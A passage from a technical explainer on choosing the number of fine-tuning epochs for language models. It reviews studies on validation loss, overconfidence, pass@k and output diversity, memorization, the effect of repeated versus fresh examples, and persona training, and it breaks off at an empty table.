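Overconfidence also made repeated attempts less useful. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 4.4 percent after one epoch to 7.4 percent after four, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5 to 63.0 percent. Both can happen because a model that is certain of a wrong answer repeats it on every attempt. If it is certain of a right answer to one problem and a wrong answer to another, it scores 50 percent however often it tries. A model that gives the right answer to each problem a probability of 10 percent scores 10 percent on average on a single attempt, but has a better than 99 percent chance of solving each problem within 50 attempts. Llama-3-8B wrote no reasoning, so many of its answers were probably guesses, and thousands of guesses can include the right number by chance. The fall is therefore better evidence that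 the model's guesses became less varied than that it got worse at mathematics.

The narrowing also shows up when sampling at a temperature of 1. In the earlier example, "big" and "huge" would fall from three outputs in ten to three in a hundred. The higher loss then reflects a real change in what users get, which matters if the product needs variety. Greedy decoding would not show this change.

### A warning about later training

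A rising validation loss can also be a sign that a model will gain less from reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on worked reasoning and then trained them further with rewards for correct answers. Mistral-Nemo-12B's score on seven math benchmarks kept improving through four epochs of fine-tuning, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score considerably, but the more it was fine-tuned, the lower it scored after reinforcement learning.

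Kang and colleagues found that, among models based on Llama-3-8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43 percent of the variation in the score after a second training stage. Validation loss on reasoning examples was a better predictor, because models whose loss had risen gained less from the second stage. Pass@k with many attempts was also a better predictor. Using these two measures raised the share of variation explained and the rank correlation by up to 0.5.

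They suggest discarding any model that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle the usual choice between 2 epochs and 8, because the longer run has both the higher loss and the higher score. Someone who plans to do reinforcement learning would have to try both, or favor the shorter run.

### Predicting quality from held-out loss

In pretraining, validation loss is a good guide to a model's ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited amount of text, and found that their benchmark results all fell on one curve when plotted against validation loss. Some of those results were losses on the correct answers, for which a close match is less surprising, but accuracy followed the same pattern.

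After fine-tuning, validation loss may no longer track task accuracy. *EvoLM* (2025) measured validation perplexity and task accuracy for many models after post-training and found correlations close to zero between them. A reward model's scores for the models' answers predicted accuracy well. But O'Neill and colleagues compared one-epoch runs of the same model on the same data and found that lower loss usually went with better answers.

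The most likely way to reconcile these results is that validation loss can fall because a model has learned more and rise because it has become more confident in one wording. Differences in learning probably affect the loss more when all the models have had one pass over the same examples, but confidence can have the larger effect when some have had eight. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

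O'Neill and colleagues tested flatness as another possible reason why models with the same loss might differ in quality. A model is flat if its loss changes little when its weights shift slightly, and some theories of training predict that flatter models generalize better. Flatness changed with learning rate and batch size as these theories predict, but among models with similar loss, the flatter ones weren't reliably better. For now, measuring flatness isn't a useful addition to the loss curve.

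You could also measure the loss on different text. *SuperValid* (2026) reports that loss on ordinary held-out text is an unreliable guide to a model's ability, and builds a validation set around the knowledge that benchmarks require. Loss on that set tracked benchmark scores closely across model families and sizes. However, the set is derived from the benchmarks it predicts, and the work covers language model training in general, so it isn't evidence about which epoch to choose when fine-tuning on a small dataset. You could still apply the idea to fine-tuning by measuring loss separately on the parts of an answer that have to be right, such as names and figures.

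### Comparing the held-out measures

The four common measures detect different problems, so one can get worse while another improves.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Overconfidence, and good wordings that have become improbable | Whether the model's own answers are good |
| Token accuracy | A top choice that matches the reference less often | Overconfidence, and good words that differ from the reference |
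| Judged quality | Answers that readers or model judges find better or worse | Facts the judge doesn't check, and sameness across samples |
| Scores on unrelated tasks | Lost knowledge or instruction following | Quality on the target task, and any ability without a test |

Scores on unrelated tasks also depend on how the model is prompted. Carlsson and colleagues describe the effect of hyperfitting on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as very small. But Llama 3.1 8B's score for labelling the sentiment of film reviews fell from 85 to 39 percent when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, it scored 90 percent both before and after hyperfitting. The model could still judge sentiment, but it relied more on examples to do the task as asked. A test that always included examples would not have shown this change.

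Computing token accuracy alongside loss takes little compute. If loss rises while token accuracy holds steady, much of the rise is probably due to overconfidence. If token accuracy also falls, the model's most likely token differs from the reference more often, and someone has to read the answers to find out whether they are worse.

Another check is to find the temperature that gives each checkpoint the lowest loss on half of the validation set, then use it to compute the loss on the other half. Rescaling removes overconfidence without changing how the model ranks the words. In the example with "large", "big" and "huge", a temperature of 3 lowers the overtrained model's loss from 1.26 to 0.81, close to the original 0.80. If a real checkpoint's loss stays high after rescaling, the model has probably changed which words it prefers, and its answers need closer examination.

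## Lost output diversity and memorized responses

A model's output can lose variety even while its answers stay good. After a long fine-tuning run, the model may give almost the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, give answers that sound alike across different prompts, or repeat training examples word for word. These problems can occur separately. A model that has memorized one answer for each of 1,000 prompts has no variety on any single prompt, but its answers still differ from prompt to prompt as much as the training responses did. If a model instead opens every reply with the same two sentences and varies the rest, its replies sound alike across prompts, even if no two are identical.

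### How to measure each problem

You can measure variety on one prompt by sampling many answers and counting the distinct final answers. You can also turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances between pairs of embeddings.

Counting distinct words or phrases can be a misleading way to measure output diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 stories per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, before and after the training that made it a reasoning model. After training, the stories varied more in wording (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but less in meaning (the average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

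You can measure variety across prompts by taking one answer to each of several prompts and checking how much the answers overlap. Peng, Li and colleagues did this in *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) for a chat system at the Chinese company Tencent. They asked each question under nine persona prompts and computed Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the nine replies share more short phrases. After ordinary fine-tuning, changing the persona often changed little more than the greeting.

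To measure recitation, you give the model the start of a training example and check whether it continues with the exact text. Running the same test on held-out examples shows how often a match would happen anyway.

### Why average accuracy hides the loss

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both score 50 percent on a single try. With four tries, the first model has a 94 percent chance of solving each problem ($1 - 0.5^4$), while the second still scores 50 percent.

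If a model solves a problem with probability $\rho$, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is $1 - (1-\rho)^k$. Averaged over many problems, the result for two tries is

$$\text{pass@2} = 1 - \left[(\text{average error rate})^2 + \text{Var}(\rho)\right]$$

where $\text{Var}(\rho)$ is the variance of the success rate from problem to problem. Both models in the example have an average error rate of 0.5. The variance is zero for the model that solves each problem half the time, so its pass@2 is 75 percent. For the other model the variance is 0.25, and its pass@2 is 50 percent. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, derive an upper limit of the same form for larger numbers of tries. Longer training usually lowers the average error rate, but if it also makes the model certain of one answer to each problem, right or wrong, the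 variance goes up and can cancel the gain.

Two finished versions of Olmo 3 show the effect on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems. With one try per problem, the reasoning version solved 87.7 percent and the ordinary chat version solved 81.2 percent. With 16 tries, the chat version led by 98.2 percent to 95.7. That lead is only four problems, but the reasoning version was well ahead with one try.

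If users see a single answer, average answer quality matters to them. Variance also matters when software samples several answers and keeps one that passes a test, or in reinforcement learning, where the model must produce a right answer before it can be rewarded for it.

### Ten epochs on math problems

Dang and colleagues trained the small models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 math examples. The examples were rewordings of problems from GSM8K and MATH, so the models may have trained on the same underlying problem more than once per epoch. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 100 solutions to every test problem.

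Accuracy on a single try kept rising with longer training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. Ruan et al. and Chen et al. saw the same pattern in their own math runs, so it doesn't seem to depend on one model or dataset.

For Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, Dang and colleagues also followed three measures of variety among the 100 solutions:

- the share of different final answers
- the share of different sequences of arithmetic operations
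- the similarity of the solutions' embeddings

All three showed less variety the longer the model trained. They would show some of this decline even if the model were only improving, because wrong solutions vary widely and a better model writes fewer of them. The fall in pass@k is stronger evidence of harm, because removing wrong answers can't lower it. Success rates on individual problems also moved towards 0 and 100 percent, as in the example of the two models.

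At its last checkpoint, Qwen-2.5-0.5B could still produce right answers that random sampling missed. Eight random samples included a right answer for 73.7 percent of problems, while the model's eight most probable distinct answers would have included one for 87.8 percent. The random samples did worse because many of them repeated the same wrong answer.

Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied and improves pass@k, but it also produces more bad tokens, which lowers accuracy on a single try.

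### A game with several best moves

A program can list every best move in a small board game, whereas it is hard to say how many good solutions a math problem has. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on tic-tac-toe and three larger variants, for 12 epochs on the game with the biggest board and 18 on the other three. They tested it on 200 positions per game, sampling eight moves for each, and measured variety as the entropy of its choices, which is zero if it always makes the same move.

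Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because a good player avoids bad moves. For a player who chooses one of the $k$ best moves with probability $p$, out of $n$ legal moves, the highest possible entropy is

$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\,\log_2 k + (1-p)\,\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability $p$. In a position with six legal moves, three of them best, a random player has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A perfect player who spreads its choices evenly over the three best moves still has 1.58 bits.

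The fine-tuned models' entropy fell well below this limit. Variety dropped sharply in the first few epochs, faster than accuracy rose, and models trained on one move per position were often close to always making the same choice long before they played well. The exact timing is uncertain because Sha and colleagues tested checkpoints only after epochs 1, 6, 12 and 18 (or 1, 4, 8 and 12). Entropy estimates from eight samples also tend to be too low, which exaggerates the gap below the limit but not the early drop.

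If the same timing holds for other data, stopping after six epochs instead of 18 would preserve little of the variety. Changing the training data preserved more. The standard set gave only one best move per position, always the first on the solver's list, while a second set gave all of them. Both had the same positions and the same number of rows, so where the second set listed three different moves, the standard set must have listed the same move three times. The models trained on all the best moves kept much more variety. Their accuracy was competitive when they also wrote out their reasoning, but often lower when they gave only a move.

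A model that always plays the one move listed in the standard set is imitating that set accurately. Such imitation accounts for much of the lost variety here, and a model doesn't need many epochs to learn it.

Raising the temperature did little to restore the variety. An increase from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the original model's entropy over whole games by 0.73, but after standard fine-tuning the same increase raised it by only 0.09.

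### How much comes from the data

The Olmo 3 results also suggest that the choice of examples matters a great deal. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of meaning on 15 tasks, from math to creative writing. The first round of supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, and it left variety 62 percent below the base model's. The chat version started from that model and was fine-tuned on 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. By the end of this fine-tuning, its variety was only 38 percent below the base model's, despite the additional training.

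This study compares stages of training without varying the number of epochs, so it can't show how much of the lost diversity comes from repetition. The two datasets also differ in more than their sources, since the second omits the reasoning and includes examples of calling software functions. But the partial recovery shows that more training doesn't always reduce diversity. Someone with 1,000 examples, all written by one model in one style, will probably get narrow outputs after any number of epochs that teaches the style well.

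The chat version lost its advantage in later stages of training and ended with 34 percent of the base model's variety, compared with 38 percent for the reasoning version. Anyone who fine-tunes a finished chat model like these instead of a base model therefore starts with most of the variety already gone.

Some of the lost diversity is not worth keeping, because it consists of different wrong answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all outputs with the variety among correct ones. On IFEval, 83 percent of the loss was also present among the correct outputs, and on math problems the figure was 57 to 64 percent. On HumanEval it was less than 10 percent, so nearly all the variety lost there was among incorrect programs.

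More variety doesn't make up for much lower accuracy, either. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 points, from 56 percent to about 80. The reasoning version started at 93 percent and gained only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly identical.

Creative writing has no single right answer. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, and 16 from the finished models to fewer than three. A model judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97 percent of the time, but it compared single stories, so, like LIMA's human comparisons, it couldn't detect how similar a model's stories were to one another.

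### When more epochs raise pass@k

Longer training doesn't always reduce pass@k. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, repeating long reasoning examples raised both pass@16 and accuracy. Dang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 long reasoning examples. The model gave fewer different answers on AIME 2024, but its pass@16 and pass@32 kept improving, more slowly after about the third epoch.

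Programming results support the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on about 380,000 worked solutions and tested it after 3, 6 and 12 billion tokens of training. With ordinary fine-tuning, pass@5 rose from 58.2 to 60.7 and then 65.7 percent. Twelve billion tokens is nearly 32,000 per example, so the longest run probably repeated many examples several times.

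The results most likely disagree because the model can already solve a larger share of problems, at least occasionally, on some benchmarks than on others. On GSM8K, the base version of Olmo 3 solved at least 94 percent of problems within 16 tries. Further training can raise such a score very little, but it can lower it by making the model give wrong answers more consistently. AIME has many problems that a lightly trained model almost never solves, and after one pass over long reasoning examples the model may not even finish its answers. If training raises the chance of solving a hard problem in one try from 1 to 10 percent, the chance of solving it within 16 tries rises from 15 to 81 percent. A few such gains can outweigh the loss of variety on other problems.

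None of these studies tested the explanation by training one model and comparing easy with hard problems. The result also depends on the number of tries. Pass@1,000 can fall even if pass@16 rises, because a correct answer with a 1 percent chance per try is nearly certain to appear in 1,000 tries, and a model that no longer produces unlikely answers loses that benefit.

### Keeping variety through a longer run

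Stopping early is one way to protect pass@k, but it gives up the later gains in accuracy. Dang and colleagues found that they could keep both by averaging the weights of two checkpoints, one from the end of the first epoch and one from later in the run:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{epoch 1}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{later}}$$

With this averaging, both single-try accuracy and pass@k kept rising as the later checkpoint moved towards the end of training. Someone who cares about pass@32 would therefore stop an ordinary run early, but train for more epochs if they planned to average.

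On MATH500, the averaged Gemma-2-2B scored 5 to 7 points higher than the last checkpoint when a vote or a reward model chose among many answers. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either the last checkpoint or an earlier one with high pass@4. The method requires a checkpoint saved after the first epoch but no extra training. Dang and colleagues tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters and warn that it may have other limitations at larger scale.

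Reinforcement learning is unlikely to restore lost diversity. Dang and colleagues proved this for a simplified case in which several strategies are equally good. The model ends up using only one of them or, if a penalty keeps it close to the starting model, uses them in their original proportions. The proof doesn't cover everything that happens in practice. The reinforcement learning stage did make the outputs of the reasoning version of Olmo 3 more varied, but only by about 4 percent of the base model's level.

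You can also add a second loss during fine-tuning, as Peng and colleagues do. For this loss, a small extra network predicts the meaning of the next stretch of text at each point in a response, using the model's internal state and some random noise. Without the noise, its best prediction would be an average of all the likely continuations, which may resemble none of them. With the noise, it can represent several separate continuations, and learning to do so pushes the main model to keep them distinct. The extra network isn't needed after training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

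On the nine personas, the added loss lowered the overlap in four-token phrases between replies from 0.452 to 0.418. The private dataset had about 170,000 examples, and all nine replies drew on the same source article, which limits how different they could be. On PersonaChat, a public dataset, the overlap fell from 0.299 to 0.233. In the coding experiment, the added loss raised pass@5 by 1.9, 3.5 and 3.0 points at the three lengths of training.

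Both versions of the coding model were still improving at the longest training length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added loss changes the best stopping point. Ruan and colleagues' math experiment is better evidence that changing the loss can do so. With their reweighted loss, scores on unfamiliar problems no longer fell between the third and tenth epochs.

### Reciting the training examples

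A model can recite only text it was trained on, so invented text is useful for testing memorization. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 1,500 documents about 100 fictional events, in styles such as news articles and blog posts. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on about 1,000 of the documents, then gave each model documents with the last 50 tokens removed and counted how often it produced the exact ending.

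The rate of completed endings was near zero before training and stayed there on the held-out documents. On the training documents, it rose with the number of epochs until the strongest models completed all the endings. After 500 updates, which is fewer than five epochs, these models were still well short of that. Larger models fitted the documents faster.

These figures probably understate how soon recitation begins in ordinary fine-tuning, because the documents made up only 5 percent of the training text and the rest came from the web. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the share to 50 or 100 percent, the models seemed to start memorizing immediately, with no period in which they also got better at predicting held-out documents. Most people who fine-tune on a small dataset train on that dataset alone. However, these experiments used plain documents, and the results may differ for responses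 to prompts.

Memorizing the words doesn't guarantee that the model can use the facts. The researchers also trained on 66 structured fact sheets about the events. Training loss fell almost to zero, but the fact sheets helped less with multiple-choice questions than any other version of the data. The model also learned fewer facts from the full documents than the scores suggest. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on documents about two thirds of the events, its accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent on questions about those events, and from 30.5 to 43.4 percent on questions about events it had never seen. Most of the improvement must have come from learning what answers in this invented world tend to look like.

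For small sets of prompts and responses, token accuracy on the training data gives a rough idea of how much a model can recite. If every token in a response is the model's top choice, greedy decoding will reproduce the whole response from the prompt. In the runs by Kopiczko and colleagues, Olmo3-7B reached a token accuracy of 92.2 percent after 8 epochs on 6,400 examples and 98.0 percent after 16 epochs on 3,200. If the misses were spread evenly, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right would be under 2 percent in the 8-epoch run and about 36 percent in the 16-epoch run. Real misses tend to cluster, so these are only estimates, but they show that recitation can become much more likely when token accuracy rises by a few points. After 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, token accuracy rounded to 100 percent, and the model could probably have recited long stretches of its training data.

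Even the hyperfitted models of Carlsson and colleagues rarely copied long passages when given unrelated prompts. The risk is greater when a user's prompt closely resembles a training prompt, since the model may then give the memorized response, including any names or details that belong to someone else. You can check for this before release by running the training prompts through the model with greedy decoding and counting how many outputs match the training responses word for word.

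## Repeating the same texts compared with showing new ones

Training on the same response many times makes a model more likely to recite it, but the other effects of a long run could have other causes. More epochs on a fixed dataset also mean more updates. A one-epoch run can match the number of updates by using more examples, but then it has far more prompts than the repeated run. Comparing the repeated run with one that uses the same few prompts just as often, but with a different response each time, would isolate the effect of repeating the responses.

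Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, included a run with repeated text in a study of math reasoning. Released models are often trained further on something unrelated, and the harm from the repeated text appeared only after Sheikh did this to the finished models.

### Three training sets, one number of updates

Sheikh started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model that already solves about 95 percent of the test problems when made to reason first. The training examples were the model's own correct solutions to other competition problems. They could teach it almost nothing new, so any later difference between the trained models should come from how the training presented the solutions. Each model got 140 LoRA updates at the same learning rate, with 32 examples per batch:

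- The "drilled" model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about 7.7 times each.
- The "once-trained" model saw solutions to 4,480 different problems once each.
- The "fresh-solution" model visited the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but nearly always saw a new correct solution.

The mildest later stage trained for one epoch on 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written responses, at the same learning rate as the reasoning training. Two harsher stages made only 20 updates, at three times that rate. One used 640 of the same instructions, and the other used short puzzles with bare answers, a format that rewards answering without thinking. The table shows percent accuracy on 221 held-out MATH-500 problems, with four attempts at each.

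| Model | Before the later stage | One epoch of instructions | Harsh, instructions | Harsh, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |

Repeated text is the remaining explanation for why only the drilled model broke down. All three trained models had the same number of updates, so that can't be the cause. The small number of problems can't be either, because the fresh-solution model had the same 579.

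The model trained repeatedly on the same texts had the highest accuracy before the later stage, so measuring accuracy at that point didn't reveal its weakness. Kopiczko and colleagues also measured their models before any such stage, so the ones they trained for 16 or 32 epochs could have the same weakness.

Sheikh got these scores by opening the model's reasoning block for it. Without that help, none of the 9B models Sheikh checked reasoned at all after the harsh instruction stage, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The drilled model then scored only 9.7 points below the once-trained one, compared with 35.4 points when both had to reason. A developer who tested the models only without that help would see them all fail and could easily miss the extra damage from repetition.

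### How much the damage varies

Training a model on its own solutions is unusual. The s1 and LIMO recipes use long solutions by a stronger model, so Sheikh repeated the experiment with solutions by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The drilled model fell from 95.0 to 33.7 percent after the harsh instruction stage and to 1.1 percent after training on bare answers. Again, a fresh solution each time the model saw a problem prevented the damage. In a gentler stage of 60 updates at the ordinary learning rate, the drilled model lost 6.9 points more than the once-trained one, compared with 13.1 points more when the solutions were its own.

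The size of the damage is hard to predict. Sheikh repeated the 9B experiment twice with new problems and new starting adapters, and drilled a second set of problems from the first run. After the harsh instruction stage, the drilled models' extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. In the gentler stage, it ranged from 13.1 to 17.8 points over three runs. Drilled versions of two other models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, also broke down in the harsh stages.

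The safe number of passes is also unclear. After 3.3 passes, the drilled 9B model lost at most 2.4 points in either harsh stage, but the 35B model lost 16.6 points after the bare answers and Nemotron lost 25.8 after the instructions. The once-trained version of Nemotron also lost 12 points after the instructions. These checkpoints had only 60 updates, so a full run of three passes over a larger set might give different results.

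Following Kopiczko and colleagues' rule of adding epochs until token accuracy nears 100 percent would not have prevented the damage. The 9B model trained repeatedly on the same texts was already fragile when its accuracy had risen from 85.1 to 90.7 percent, and following the rule would have meant training it for more epochs.

### The reasoning comes back quickly

The later training suppressed the drilled model's reasoning without erasing it. Sheikh trained the version that had fallen to 59.3 percent on correct solutions to problems it had never seen. One update of 32 examples raised its score to 84.7 percent, and five updates raised it to 93.9 percent. The version that had fallen to 22.5 percent recovered to 92.8 percent after five updates.

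Twenty updates on answers to general chat prompts, in which the model reasoned before replying, also restored both versions to more than 92 percent, so the examples didn't have to be about math. Adding the word "Wait" when the model stopped early helped much less, raising the first version only from 59.3 to 71.7 percent. All the training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, so recovery may be harder after full fine-tuning.

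Replaying a little of the old data can also prevent the damage. In the gentler stage, Sheikh replaced 2 of the 32 examples in each batch (6.25 percent) with texts from the model's own reasoning training. The drilled model's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Sheikh didn't try this in the harsh stages. A developer who runs both rounds of training can easily replay old data, but someone who adapts a released model often doesn't have its original training data.

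### Overconfidence doesn't seem to be enough

Since long training makes a model overconfident, overconfidence might be what makes the drilled model fragile. Sheikh measured how far each trained model had moved away from the base model's own solutions:

$$B = \text{average of } \big[\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{trained}}(y_t)\big]$$

The average is over the tokens $y_t$ of solutions written by the base model, with each token's probability conditioned on the text before it. The drilled model had a $B$ of 0.111 nats, so it gave a typical token about 10 percent less probability than the base model did. The once-trained model had a $B of 0.0004 nats. Most of the drilled model's $B$ came from positions where it had the same top choice as the base model but gave that choice even more probability.

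To produce overconfidence without repetition, Sheikh trained another model once on each of about 4,450 solutions that the base model had written at a temperature of 0.5, which favors its most likely wordings. This model's $B$ was 0.082, about three quarters of the drilled model's 0.111, but after both harsh stages its loss was within two points of the once-trained model's. This is evidence against overconfidence as a full explanation, though the extra loss may appear only above a threshold between 0.082 and 0.111. In an exploratory experiment on an arithmetic task, a drilled model with a $B$ of only 0.0085 still lost 27 points.

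### When the skill is new

The base model could already do the math in these experiments. Sheikh also tested a skill it lacked, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved 0.2 percent of these problems. After the same 140 updates on worked solutions, the once-trained model solved 66.3 percent, the fresh-solution model 58.1 percent, and the drilled model 37.9 percent.

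These scores separate two effects of training repeatedly on a small set. Having fewer problems lowered the score by about 8 points, and seeing the same solutions again lowered it by another 20. Here the drop appeared immediately, and the model trained on repeated solutions was not especially fragile afterwards. In the gentler later stage it lost 11 points, compared with 16 for the once-trained model and 19 for the one given fresh solutions, although it also started from a lower score. The harsh stage nearly eliminated the skill in all three models.

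The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and nobody else appears to have repeated it yet. Sheikh recorded the predictions for each experiment in advance, which is a strength. Of the 70 predictions, 50 held, 17 failed at least in part and 3 couldn't be judged. Twelve of the failures were about the arithmetic task, and the predictions behind the main result held.

### Several responses to each prompt

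In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence on fresh responses, this time without a later stage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other subjects. Responses from a copy of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning worked best. With one correct response per problem from this copy, about 14,500 in all, the fine-tuned model averaged 38.7. With eight responses per problem, right and wrong, it averaged 43.7, almost the same as the copy itself (43.8).

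That comparison gave the larger set more than nine times as much training. Hou and colleagues also kept the amount of training about the same and varied how many of the eight responses per problem the model saw. It trained on four responses per problem for two epochs, two for four epochs, or one for eight epochs. The average score on other subjects fell as the number of distinct responses fell. The prompts didn't change, so this result supports training on new responses rather than repeating old ones.

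This is weaker evidence than Sheikh's. Hou and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, and they didn't repeat the runs with other random seeds. About 71 percent of the responses had a wrong final answer, so a model trained eight times on one random response to a problem will often be trained only on a wrong one, even when the full set includes several right ones. Some of the benefit of variety may therefore come from a better chance of including a correct solution.

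The benchmark average is also hard to interpret. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing should score around 10 percent, but a model trained on one response per problem from a stronger teacher scored 1.1. It must usually have failed to answer in the expected format. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for about 70 percent of the gap between the average scores of 38.7 and 43.8. The paper reports only averages for the larger datasets, so the improvement could come partly from better formatting.

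Hou and colleagues suggest that extra responses help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They had a model label the methods in each response, then removed the responses that used the rarest ones. Models trained on the remaining data gave 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers that used a rare method, compared with 108 for models trained on the ordinary data. This shows that models pick up rare methods from the training data and use them in their answers, but not how much those methods contribute to the overall score.

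Work on other kinds of data also favors varied responses. Sha and colleagues' game-playing models kept more variety when trained on several best moves for a position instead of one repeated move. Sheikh cites Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that models tend to forget a fact faster if they learned it from identical text than from paraphrases. Sheikh also cites Wen and Zhang (2025), who found that paraphrases help edited facts survive later fine-tuning. None of these studies tests paraphrased chat responses, but sampling or writing a few alternative answers to each prompt seems worth trying before adding more epochs.

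### Why two matched comparisons disagree

Kopiczko and colleagues got higher accuracy from repeating a few long reasoning examples many times than from showing many examples once, at the same number of updates. But O'Neill and colleagues got lower validation loss from new examples than from a second pass over old ones, for the same amount of training.

The most obvious difference is that Kopiczko and colleagues judged their models by accuracy, while O'Neill and colleagues used loss. Validation loss also rose with more epochs in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, even as accuracy improved, so they would probably have preferred new examples too if they had judged by loss. O'Neill and colleagues might have found little difference, or even an advantage for repetition, if they had compared the same runs by task score.

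Loss and problem-solving agreed in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, but on two benchmarks the share of problems solved within 100 attempts changed by only about one percentage point over the first three epochs. That change is too small to show that the two measures usually agree.

The amount of repetition also differed, with O'Neill and colleagues comparing one pass with two, while Kopiczko and colleagues went up to 256. But this can't explain their opposite results, because Kopiczko and colleagues already found two passes better than one.

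The models and responses probably matter more. Kopiczko and colleagues' models had no instruction training and often failed to finish their long answers after one pass, a large problem that repetition could easily fix. O'Neill and colleagues' answers were much shorter. They call their starting models base models, but Qwen3-8B's IFEval score before training suggests it could already follow instructions. A model like that needs few passes to learn to finish a short answer.

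The training data also served different purposes. Kopiczko and colleagues' examples covered many subjects and may mostly have drawn out reasoning the model could already do. Each of O'Neill and colleagues' datasets covered one customer's task, and every response passed the same evaluation. A new example can show another case of that task without contradicting the earlier ones, while a second pass over the same examples adds no new cases.

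The other comparisons with about the same amount of training help test these explanations:

| Study | What the model had to learn | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Long reasoning | Accuracy | Repeated examples |
| Ren and colleagues | Long reasoning | Accuracy | Repeated examples |
| Sheikh, competition math | Almost nothing | Accuracy | About equal |
| Sheikh, base-7 multiplication | An unfamiliar procedure | Accuracy | New examples |
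| Hou and colleagues | Math reasoning | Accuracy in other subjects | New responses |
| O'Neill and colleagues | One customer's task | Validation loss | New examples |

On Sheikh's multiplication task, new examples led to higher accuracy than repetition too, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the results. Most results in the table fit a pattern in which repetition helps when the model has the ability but needs practice using it in long answers, and new examples help when it has to learn how to do the task.

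Hou and colleagues' result doesn't fit that pattern well. They also trained a base model on math reasoning, but got better scores from new responses than from repeated ones. Their single pass covered about 138,000 responses, nearly three times as many as Kopiczko and colleagues' largest set, so it may have been long enough to teach the format without repetition, though nobody has tested this. A useful experiment would be to train one model on both short and long responses, with the same number of updates, and report both accuracy and validation loss.

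## Epoch counts in character and persona fine-tuning

A model trained to play a character should stay in character on prompts unlike those in its training data. If the training data is 1,000 replies by a dry, patient tutor, the model should answer questions about tax law and failed exams as that tutor would, even if no example covers either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. By this definition, a speaker can be formal at work and casual with friends, but their values have to stay consistent. A model could therefore learn all the tutor's favorite phrases without learning the character.

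Characters are also hard to score. A program can check the number at the end of a math solution, but thousands of different replies to one question could be in character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used 25,000 replies to rank about 150 traits by how strongly a model favored each one. For each reply, they told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to say which. Another model then inferred the choice from the reply. The descriptions used in training covered only the wanted behavior, but the trained models also began to avoid the opposite traits.

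### Signs of too few passes

After too few passes, a character may appear only on familiar topics, or vanish as soon as the user pushes against it.

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a poetic one, into three open chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, a stronger model answered prompts in character, and the model being trained answered the same prompts in its ordinary voice. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, to make the in-character answers more likely relative to the ordinary ones. In the second stage, each model wrote about its own character and talked with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on that text.

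They then tried to break the character by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 new prompts. A small classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had written each reply. Models that had only a system prompt describing the persona often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The fine-tuned models stayed in character more often, and the second stage improved this further.

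In another test, the original model gave the first reply in its generic voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. The table shows the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) for recognizing the intended persona in that second reply.

| Model | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
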